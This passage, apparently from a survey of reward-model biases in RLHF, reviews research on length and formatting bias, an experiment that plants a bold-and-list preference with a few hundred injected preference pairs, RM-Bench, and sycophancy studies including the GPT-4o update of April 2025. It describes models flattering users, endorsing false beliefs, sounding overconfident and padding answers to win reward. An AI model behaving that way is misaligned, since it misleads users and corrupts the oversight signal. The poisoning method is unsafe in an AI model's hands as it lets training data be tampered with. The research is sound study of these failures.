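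PPO lengthened the answers of all three models, but the largest increase was in Alpaca, whose reward model had the weakest correlation between length and reward. Alpaca's answers grew by 34%, compared with 7% for LLaMA and 2% for BLOOMZ. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that answers can grow much longer even when the correlation before training is weak.

In a separate test on summarizing posts, Shen and colleagues removed the KL penalty. Average summary length grew from 51 to 220, and GPT-4 chose the policy trained with the penalty, 58% to 42%. Summaries are supposed to be short, so the extra length was plainly a fault here.

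### How much of length is information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object that length is only a proxy for what judges reward. They split an answer's quality into two parts. *Desirability* is the probability that a judge will accept the answer, which depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and tone but not on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information the answer contains given the instruction, measured by conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length. They assume that quality rises with their sum. If they are right, a judge who picks the longer answer is often picking the more informative one.

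The researchers tested the idea on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. GPT-4 wrote answers under various prompts, then judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate means no difference. To change desirability, they asked for biased, illogical, inconsistent or toxic answers while keeping information mass roughly constant. All of these lost heavily, as did answers that digressed into trivia. An ordinary answer pasted three times also fell below 50%, although repeating it tripled the length without adding information.

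The experiment varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 preferred the concise answers 16.0% of the time and the detailed ones 65.8% of the time. People showed a similar pattern and, if anything, a stronger dislike of brevity. When 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry saw the answers side by side in random order, they preferred the concise ones 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6% of the time.

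The researchers also had GPT-4 write answers to fit five ranges of length and compared them with ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average words | Win rate | Information mass |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 364 |
| 355 | 47.3% | 414 |
| 541 | 62.6% | 435 |
| 708 | 71.2% | 447 |
| 913 | 67.0% | 456 |

Lengthening an answer from 146 to 355 words adds about 51 to the information mass, but lengthening it from 708 to 913 adds only 9, and the win rate falls. A judge who simply liked length would have favored the longest answers most. When *Bias Fitting* fitted a curve to its own reward model, the reward similarly rose steeply with length for short answers, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest ones.

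Hu and colleagues also ran ten common reward models on the concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. The researchers present this as length bias, but it need not be, since they also report that human raters ranked the answers in the same order.

The experiments could still be biased. Asking for an answer that covers "all relevant aspects thoroughly" may make the answer more desirable as well as more informative, so the experiments do not cleanly separate these two qualities. Entropy also does not measure whether the reader needs the information. In one example, the task was to say whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer with hundreds of words of reasoning, while the human raters preferred a shorter one.

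More capable judges also seem better at distinguishing information from length. When the researchers used the small Llama 3 8B as the judge, the answers pasted three times did much better. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained were about that size, so both papers may be right about the judges they studied.

When the human raters compared answers of similar length, the share preferring the detailed answers fell from 61.6% to 56.0%, and the share preferring the concise ones rose from 10.8% to 29.6%. The gap between the two shares shrank by about half. This comparison cannot show whether the lost half came from padding or information, because holding length fixed removes both. Rankings that control for length have the same ambiguity.

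### When people want more words

Many users want longer answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people from many countries rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on average, after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote the response. The association was stronger for long prompts and controversial topics, where there is more to cover.

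In written comments, 24% of PRISM participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, so these requests reflect real differences between users. But the median response was only 57 words long, so people who asked for longer answers may still have wanted fewer than 700 words.

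The ratings don't show whether the longer answers deserved their higher scores. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but they did not check the facts. In a small study of health advice, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants who received long answers tended to scan them for what they needed, yet mostly said they valued the length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate ratings of accuracy and harm. The preferred answers were systematically longer, even where they were no better on safety. A reader who can't verify medical advice may take thoroughness as a sign of care and prefer the longer answer, and a reward model trained on that reader's choices will learn the same preference.

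But cutting length can remove things that matter. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models with and without a note that the user prefers short answers. With the note, answers were 14 percentage points more likely to leave out an item critical to the user's decision. Among answers of equal length the difference was only 3 points, so most of the increase came from the shortening itself. The models did cut critical items less than optional ones. For example, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shrank from 478 words to 84, while the share of critical items it kept fell from 88% to 70% and the share of optional items fell from 45% to 23%. A reward model that ignored length could still learn to reward critical items directly, but one that penalized length would push a policy toward leaving them out.

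The right length also depends on the question. The annotation guide for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, tells annotators to judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for, so two answers of the same length can count as verbose in one case and succinct in another. A bare "yes" is enough for some questions but useless for others, and no single weight on length, positive or negative, can express this difference.

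### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models depend on length much less than those of 2023. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model picked the best of five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were on average only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the model picked the longest answer 31% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. For answers to the same prompt, the correlations between reward and length ranged from −0.06 to 0.13, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for the models that Singhal and colleagues trained. Some of the curated models overcorrect and penalize verbosity, even in correct answers. When answers to many different prompts were pooled, the same four models still gave longer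 answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These pooled correlations are little guide to what a policy will learn, because scores for different prompts are not comparable, and both PPO and best-of-N favor whichever answer scores higher on the same prompt.

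## Lists, bold type, links and emojis

A policy can bold a few phrases or break a paragraph into bullets even more easily than it can add words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied six such features alongside length: bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links, and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They also showed that a few hundred preference pairs can teach a reward model to favor one of these features.

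### Who prefers formatted answers

The researchers first counted how often each feature appears in chosen and rejected answers. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots, judged the pairs in one dataset. GPT-4 judged the pairs in AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, and RLHFlow-Preference combines open datasets that used various judges. Each cell gives the percentage of chosen answers with the feature, then the percentage of rejected answers with it.

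| | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.6 / 4.5 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 2.4 / 1.7 |
| List | 38.8 / 31.7 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 15.0 / 10.8 |
| Emoji | 0.7 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5 / 15.8 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 22.5 / 24.0 | 15.4 / 15.9 |
| Link | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 3.2 / 2.3 | 2.2 / 1.9 |
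| Affirmative opening | 7.3 / 6.5 | 10.1 / 9.1 | 10.9 / 11.7 | 5.6 / 5.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually favors these features more than people do. The largest gap, for bold type in AlpacaEval, is weak evidence for this because AlpacaEval compares every chatbot's answers with GPT-4's own. If GPT-4's answers often use bold and usually win, bold will be more common among the winners even if the judge doesn't favor it. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was also the judge, the gap is only about half a point. They suggest that formatting mattered less there because GPT-4 scored specific qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, instead of giving a general verdict.

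To hold content fixed, they took 200 answers with each feature, removed the feature, and had GPT-4 and six other preference models compare the two versions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the feature, counting ties as half a win.

| | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
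| Skywork-Critic, which generates a verdict | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias, a retrained FsfairX | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

A high win rate shows that a preference is consistent, but the preference may be weak. A reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so even a gap of 0.001 counts as a full win. GPT-4 could declare a tie and did so in 53% of the list comparisons, but it preferred the version without the list in only 2.5%. The test had no human judges, so the evidence about people comes from the Arena counts, where the two answers differ in much more than formatting.

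FsfairX was trained on RLHFlow-Preference, and its preferences run in the same direction as the dataset's on all six features. This includes a preference against emojis, which appear in 0.49% of the chosen answers and 0.61% of the rejected ones. But such counts do not always predict what a model learns. Zephyr, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback, preferred exclamation marks 72% of the time and bold type only 37.5%, both contrary to the pattern in its training data. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, has a stronger preference for lists than the original.

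Formatting can also outweigh differences in content. The researchers showed GPT-4 two correct answers to a question about the length of a building's shadow. It preferred the more rigorous one, but switched to the other when they put parts of it in bold. They give this as an illustration and do not report how often such reversals happen.

### The injection experiment

Zhang and colleagues then created a formatting bias on purpose.

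1. They took about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback in which GPT-4's scores for the two answers differed by more than one point. For the baseline, they deleted every sample that contained bold type or a list.
2. They made new pairs from answers that did contain bold type or a list. Each pair consisted of the original answer and a copy without the formatting, with the original marked as chosen.
3. They added a small number of these pairs to the baseline data and trained a reward model on the mixture for one epoch, starting from Llama 3 8B.
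4. They tested the reward model on the 200 pairs that differed only in that feature.

Relative to 71,600 pairs, the four amounts they added come to about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs.

| Pairs added | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points near a win rate of 50%, so chance could explain the first increase for bold but not the first increase for lists. The reward model slightly favored bold even when its preference data contained no bold text, perhaps because of what Llama had learned earlier.

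Deleting formatted answers is also expensive. In a related test, it removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate.

### Why a few hundred pairs are enough

A pair provides direct evidence about the value of bold only if exactly one of its answers uses bold. In the cleaned dataset, only the injected pairs were like this, and the bold answer won every time. A larger Bradley-Terry weight on bold therefore always fits the data better, whether there are 100 such pairs or 1,000. The number of pairs affects only how fast the weight grows during training.

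The preference for bold can grow quickly because bold is easy to detect. The same few characters mark it in every answer, and the two versions in each injected pair are otherwise identical, so every injected pair pushes the model in the same direction. Each training step used 128 pairs, so when 0.7% of pairs were injected, each step included about one. Correctness is harder to learn because different errors, such as an arithmetic slip and a wrong date, have no such mark in common.

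Pairs in which the bold answer loses would have limited the effect. Suppose that in another 2% of pairs, only one answer uses bold, and it wins half the time. After an injection of 0.7%, the bold answer wins 63% of the pairs in which only one answer uses bold, so a model with bold as its only input fits a score gap of 0.53. If such evenly split pairs made up 40% of the original data instead, the same injection would raise bold's win rate to only 50.9%, and the gap would be 0.03.

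A rare feature is therefore more vulnerable to accidental bias than a common one. In the full UltraFeedback data, about 3% of answers use bold and about 30% contain a list, so there are far more potential counterexamples to a bias toward lists than to a bias toward bold. The researchers had removed such counterexamples by deleting the formatted answers.

### From the reward model to the policy

The reward model's learned preference for bold and lists increased formatting through best-of-N sampling, without any further training. The researchers sampled answers from Llama 3 8B and selected among them using a reward model with both injected biases. As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The baseline reward model also increased both shares.

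Training had a larger effect. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold and trained it in three ways with the same biased reward model. Offline DPO sampled answers once, from the starting model. Iterative DPO used the same number of prompts over three rounds and sampled new answers from the updated policy in each round. PPO also learned from the policy's latest answers. The last row shows a comparison model that other researchers trained from the same starting model with iterative DPO, but with an ordinary reward model trained on more data.

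| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| Iterative DPO, ordinary reward model | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |

The methods that kept sampling new answers amplified formatting most, since a policy that has begun to use bold produces more bold answers for the reward model to score highly. But the injected pairs may not explain all of the increase, because the policy trained with an ordinary reward model used bold even more, and that model's preference data contained no injected pairs.

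The rising AlpacaEval win rate is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4, which judges that test, itself favors bold text. Iterative DPO hardly changed scores on two tests with checkable answers. The score on MATH rose from 30.0% to 30.7%, and the score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 63.4% to 62.8%.

### RM-Bench

Many tests of reward models pair an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model can pass by recognizing the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a test of 1,327 prompts in which recognizing a stronger model's style doesn't help. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. In chat, the researchers induced it to add a factual error. In math and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had a right and a wrong solution. Safety prompts test whether a reward model prefers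 a refusal when the request is harmful and an answer when it is harmless.

GPT-4o then rewrote both answers, so that each exists in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. They fall into three groups:

- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
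- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

One prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer describes it as a thought experiment about quantum superposition, while the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points for the right concept, 0.5 for detail, and 0.1 for Markdown. The table shows which comparisons the model gets right, with each answer's score in parentheses.

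| Correct answer | Wrong, concise (0.0) | Wrong, detailed (0.5) | Wrong, Markdown (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise (0.2) | Normal: right | Hard: wrong | Hard: wrong |
| Detailed (0.7) | Easy: right | Normal: right | Hard: right |
| Markdown (0.8) | Easy: right | Easy: right | Normal: right |

It scores 100% on Easy, 100% on Normal and 33% on Hard. A model that ignored content would score 100%, about 50% and 0%, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. A strong style bias may therefore not show in the overall average, but it does show in the gap between the Easy and Hard scores.

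A real reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, shows the same problem. It gave a correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 points. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

### Ordinary and heavily curated reward models

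Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and most did worse than chance on Hard. Wang, Donoway and Murfet later trained Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 public preference pairs as the baseline for a debiasing method, and it did no better (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). By contrast, Liu, Zeng and colleagues used 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025).

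| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen2 7B (2024) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron 340B Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B baseline (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

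SOLAR, a DPO model, has the best Hard score of the 2024 models in the table, but only because it has a slight bias against elaborate answers, which lowers its Easy score far more than it raises its Hard score.

Style lowers a reward model's accuracy most where the model can barely judge the content. On code, the Gemma baseline scored 52% on Normal, close to chance, and 29% on Hard. On prompts that call for a refusal, it scored 99% on Normal and 97% on Hard. This fits the earlier result that a spurious feature gains weight when the model measures quality imperfectly.

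The Skywork team improved the labels but kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. People checked a core set of pairs, looking up facts with search engines and running code. AI judges then labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. In each of eight rounds, the team looked for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. A final stage filtered millions of pairs automatically. None of these steps specifically targeted formatting.

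The base model also affects the score. Trained on the same data, the version built on Qwen3 8B averaged 82.6% on RM-Bench, compared with 92.8% for the version built on Llama 3.1 8B.

RM-Bench does not fully separate formatting from length. It has no short Markdown answers, and in the safety domain the correct Markdown answers average 385 tokens, compared with 172 for the detailed plain ones. When Wang and colleagues reweighted their training pairs to improve Hard scores, the new weights were slightly lower for pairs whose chosen answer had more bullets or headings. This relationship almost disappeared among pairs of similar length, so length explained most of it.

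### When formatting predicts the right answer on a benchmark

Benchmarks can also have spurious features. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for them in RewardBench 2, a widely used test. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on it in March 2026, according to Fein and colleagues. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns and write each as a short piece of code that returns true or false. They kept a pattern only if it predicted which answers were chosen in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

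The direction of the association depends on the subset:

- In Focus, which tests whether answers stay on topic, the benchmark rejects 82% of answers longer than 300 words. The reported odds ratio of 6.4 implies that it rejects only about 42% of the shorter ones. Having more than three bullet points is almost as strong a sign of rejection.
- In Factuality, 47% of answers with Markdown headings are the chosen ones, compared with about 24% of answers without them.
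- In Safety, 89% of answers that contain an apology are the chosen ones, compared with about 24% of the rest.
- In Precise IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed.

A reward model that penalized long, bulleted answers could therefore score higher on Focus without getting better at recognizing relevance. A developer who used Focus to test a length-bias correction might mistake an overcorrection for success. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models on these patterns, so it is unknown how much the patterns inflate actual scores.

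Some of the patterns may not be spurious. A polite refusal usually contains an apology, so in Safety the apology may be part of what the benchmark is meant to reward. Ravuru and Srivastava found something similar with film reviews, where words such as "terrible" predict a negative label because they express the opinion the classifier has to detect.

RM-Bench is less vulnerable to these shortcuts because every correct and every wrong answer appears in all three styles. But its wrong chat answers are longer on average than the correct ones of the same style (406 tokens versus 351 in detailed plain text), so a preference for length can lower a model's score on Normal too.

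### When formatting helps the reader

Zhang and colleagues compare answers that differ only in formatting and treat a 50% win rate as unbiased, which assumes that formatting has no value. But formatting that makes instructions easier to follow is part of an answer's quality. Someone fixing brakes, for example, has a good reason to prefer a numbered list, because she can find the second step faster than in a paragraph.

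As with length, the value of these features depends on the request. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is to assign a headline to one of seven news categories. Putting the answer "Arts & Culture" in bold adds no information, yet the bold version was preferred. Another prompt asks for a casual Twitter bio, where the user may want emojis. The value of a link is harder to judge, because a reward model cannot tell from the text alone whether the link works and supports the claim.

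A reward model can score perfectly on RM-Bench and still favor formatting. If the reward model in the Schrödinger example gave 0.7 points for the right concept instead of 0.2, it would get all nine comparisons right and still add 0.1 for Markdown. That bonus is reasonable when Markdown makes the answer clearer. But if the model adds the same 0.1 on every prompt, a policy can increase its reward by formatting the three-word answer too.

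## Agreement, flattery and confident tone

Two answers of the same length and layout can still differ in whether they agree with the user, praise her or sound confident. Suppose a cyclist writes, "I'm going to oil my rims to stop the squealing. Good idea?" One answer warns that oil will keep the brake pads from gripping. The other calls it a clever fix and explains how to apply the oil. The second answer shows what researchers call *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the cyclist prefers that answer, counting words or bullet points won't explain why, so someone has to read the answers to find sycophancy in preference data.

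### What 15,000 pairs reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from the Anthropic project and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature counted as +1, −1 or 0. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression of people's choices on these numbers, with a prior that pulled small weights toward zero. This Bradley-Terry model with 23 named inputs predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

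With the others held fixed, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. Being true and agreeing with the user therefore each improved an answer's chances separately, and the two conflict on a prompt like the cyclist's.

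The weight on agreement is an imperfect measure of sycophancy. GPT-4 had to say which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", which would include giving vegetarian recipes to someone who asked for them, and that isn't sycophantic. GPT-4 also judged truthfulness, and presumably made mistakes. If users are usually right, those mistakes could let agreement gain weight as a stand-in for truth, just as length can stand in for imperfectly measured quality. Sharma and colleagues refitted the model without various features and parts of the data, and the ranking was fairly stable, but refitting can't correct GPT-4's labeling errors.

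### Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model

The researchers next optimized answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on these comparisons. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: praising an argument more when the user likes it, changing a factual answer to fit the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling, which selects the answer the reward model scores highest from N candidates, reduced answer-changing and mistake-repeating with N up to 32. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased praise and mistake-repeating increased. All three kinds were present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

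For comparison, the researchers built a less sycophantic reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation. Best-of-N consistently chose less sycophantic answers with this version than with the ordinary one. So even where the ordinary reward model reduced sycophancy, it left some that the same network could have detected with the added request.

In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure doesn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of detail, because the plain corrections gave no explanation. When the correction did explain the error, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The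 agreeing answers were unusually strong because the researchers had drawn 4,096 for each prompt and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest.

Similarly, crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. So a person can choose an answer that flatters someone else's false belief just because the answer is convincing.

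### Confident wording and factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that tone distorts annotators' judgments even when they are asked to mark factual errors instead of giving an overall preference. The researchers had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different instructions, including one that asked for an authoritative, persuasive style and another that asked for a cautious, uncertain one. Crowdworkers who could not see the instructions marked errors in the answers, and separate groups rated quality and assertiveness. The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

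The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. These comparisons exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers. The researchers, who supplied the expert labels, knew the hypothesis, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

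Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, this could mean that confident wording raises ratings or that good answers sound more confident. The error labels are more informative because the annotators were answering a question with a right answer. A reward model could fit such labels perfectly and still learn to reward confidence, because the mismeasurement is already in the labels.

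In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stated confidence affects reward models' preferences. They made two copies of answers from the benchmark RewardBench, identical except for an added confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 in one copy and 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the benchmark marks the answer as chosen or rejected. Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the models must have generalized from something else, perhaps assertive wording.

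Policies trained with PPO or DPO also stated higher confidence than the models they started from, and PPO made stated confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each answer, so that high confidence beats low confidence on chosen answers and loses to it on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO:

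adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score without the confidence line, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if it states a confidence of 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it states 0.1. The signs are reversed for an answer that scores one point below average. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the first method cut the calibration error of Llama 3 8B by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73.

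Both methods tie confidence to whether an answer is chosen or scores well, without checking whether it is correct, so they help only as far as choices and scores reflect correctness. If annotators overlook errors in assertive answers, the corrected policy will learn to state high confidence in the same errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy appeared on a much larger scale when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The rollout began on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

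*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, reports that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the several that OpenAI already combined during reinforcement learning. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Offline evaluations before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched the model.

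OpenAI is more tentative about the cause than about what it did and saw. Its "early assessment" is that the changes may have combined to tip the model toward sycophancy. It believes that they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more firmly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested its role directly.

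The failure of the A/B test is easier to explain. The test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would do well on both the test and the signal.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase, rely more on hands-on testing, and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

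### When optimization increases agreement

Claude 2's reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy and not others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what decides the direction. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. The optimal policy, as before, weights each answer by exp(r/β). Write m₁ for the average of that weight among agreeing answers, m₀ for the average among corrections, and p for the share of agreeing answers at the start. Then

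change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average weight over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, p is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

With a strong KL penalty, whether training makes agreement more common depends mainly on the average rewards of agreeing answers and corrections. With a weak penalty, the highest-scoring answers matter most, which can reverse the result. Suppose 20% of answers agree with the cyclist about the oil, and the rest are corrections that each score 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 4, so they average 0.4. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 4, the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, to 19%. With β = 1, it rises to 37%, most of them charming.

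The same paper traces the reward back to the labels. As with bold type, direct evidence comes only from mixed pairs, which here contain one agreeing answer and one correction. Each mixed pair has its own log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even though the reward leans toward correction. This happens, for example, if they win 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, because the average log-odds is then about −0.09.

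Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took many factual questions, added a false belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A reward model can therefore score corrections higher on most prompts and still make a policy more sycophantic on a large minority, which fits the mixed results for Claude 2. However, the researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the answers are not a natural sample of what a policy would write.

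The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from agreeing answers to these prompts. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is already smaller than m₀. In the example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.85 points and brings agreement back to 20%. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of any two agreeing answers, so charming ones still displace plain ones.

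The correction is so far only a theoretical result. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The correction also requires a detector that recognizes agreement, including implicit agreement, and a way to tell which users are mistaken. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

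### Sycophancy from pairs that do not show it

In that theory, sycophancy comes from people choosing answers that agree with the user. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that it can also come from preference pairs in which the chosen answers agree with users no more than the rejected ones do. They studied OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and a copy of the model from each training stage. Their test uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly at first. The user then objects in one of eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?", and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer.

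About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs come from a method called delta learning, which uses no judge. A large model, Qwen3-32B, writes every chosen answer, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes every rejected answer. The large model is usually better, and the policy is supposed to learn from the difference. But the large model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

| Preference training of OLMo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned |
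|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned on sample answers only) | 12% |
| DPO on the full published dataset | 32% |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone | 35% |
| The same pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% |

The pairs themselves do not appear to favor sycophantic answers. Only 4% of the full dataset is multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact, none of them sycophantic. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

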